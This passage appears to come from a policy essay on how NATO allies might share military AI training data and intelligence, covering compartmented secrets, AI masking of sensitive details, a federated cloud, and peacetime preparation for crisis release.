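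The case for tighter compartments is that allies cannot take a secret back. If A withholds a dataset today, it can release it next year, but once a thief has copied it from C, A can only limit the damage. Vandier shares part of this concern, and Adevărul quotes him as calling the storage of secrets in a commercial cloud a major problem, even though military AI depends on such clouds. Every extra partner with a full copy also adds a supply chain to secure, and NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, wants to secure "every step" of the defence supply chain, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO urges defence tech firms to act as 'partners' in global security*.

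Vandier proposes letting AI select what an ally needs and mask the rest. A could send C a launcher's position without revealing which satellite saw it. This would work best for outputs such as map symbols, where A knows what C wants. Masking training frames is harder, because the shape of a hillside may reveal where a drone flew even after software has deleted the coordinates. The masking program would also need access to all of A's secrets, so A should run it on its own side of the gateway.

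The Atlantic Council paper proposes a federated cloud, which is a similar compromise. It recommends that allies base their trust on technical measures that others can verify, and that NATO require common standards for all new intelligence and surveillance systems by 2029. Governments would still have to agree to share, but common standards would make sharing quicker once they had.

The allies could meet Beeck's objection and keep the compartments by preparing in peacetime and releasing the data only in a crisis. They could agree on labels, test the gateways and exchange keys now, and A could promise to open its feed of map symbols on the first day of a war. The same plan would fail for the vehicle detector, because engineers may need weeks to train and test a model on A's frames. If A withholds the frames until war starts, its allies will fight the first battles with a detector that wasn't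 trained on them.
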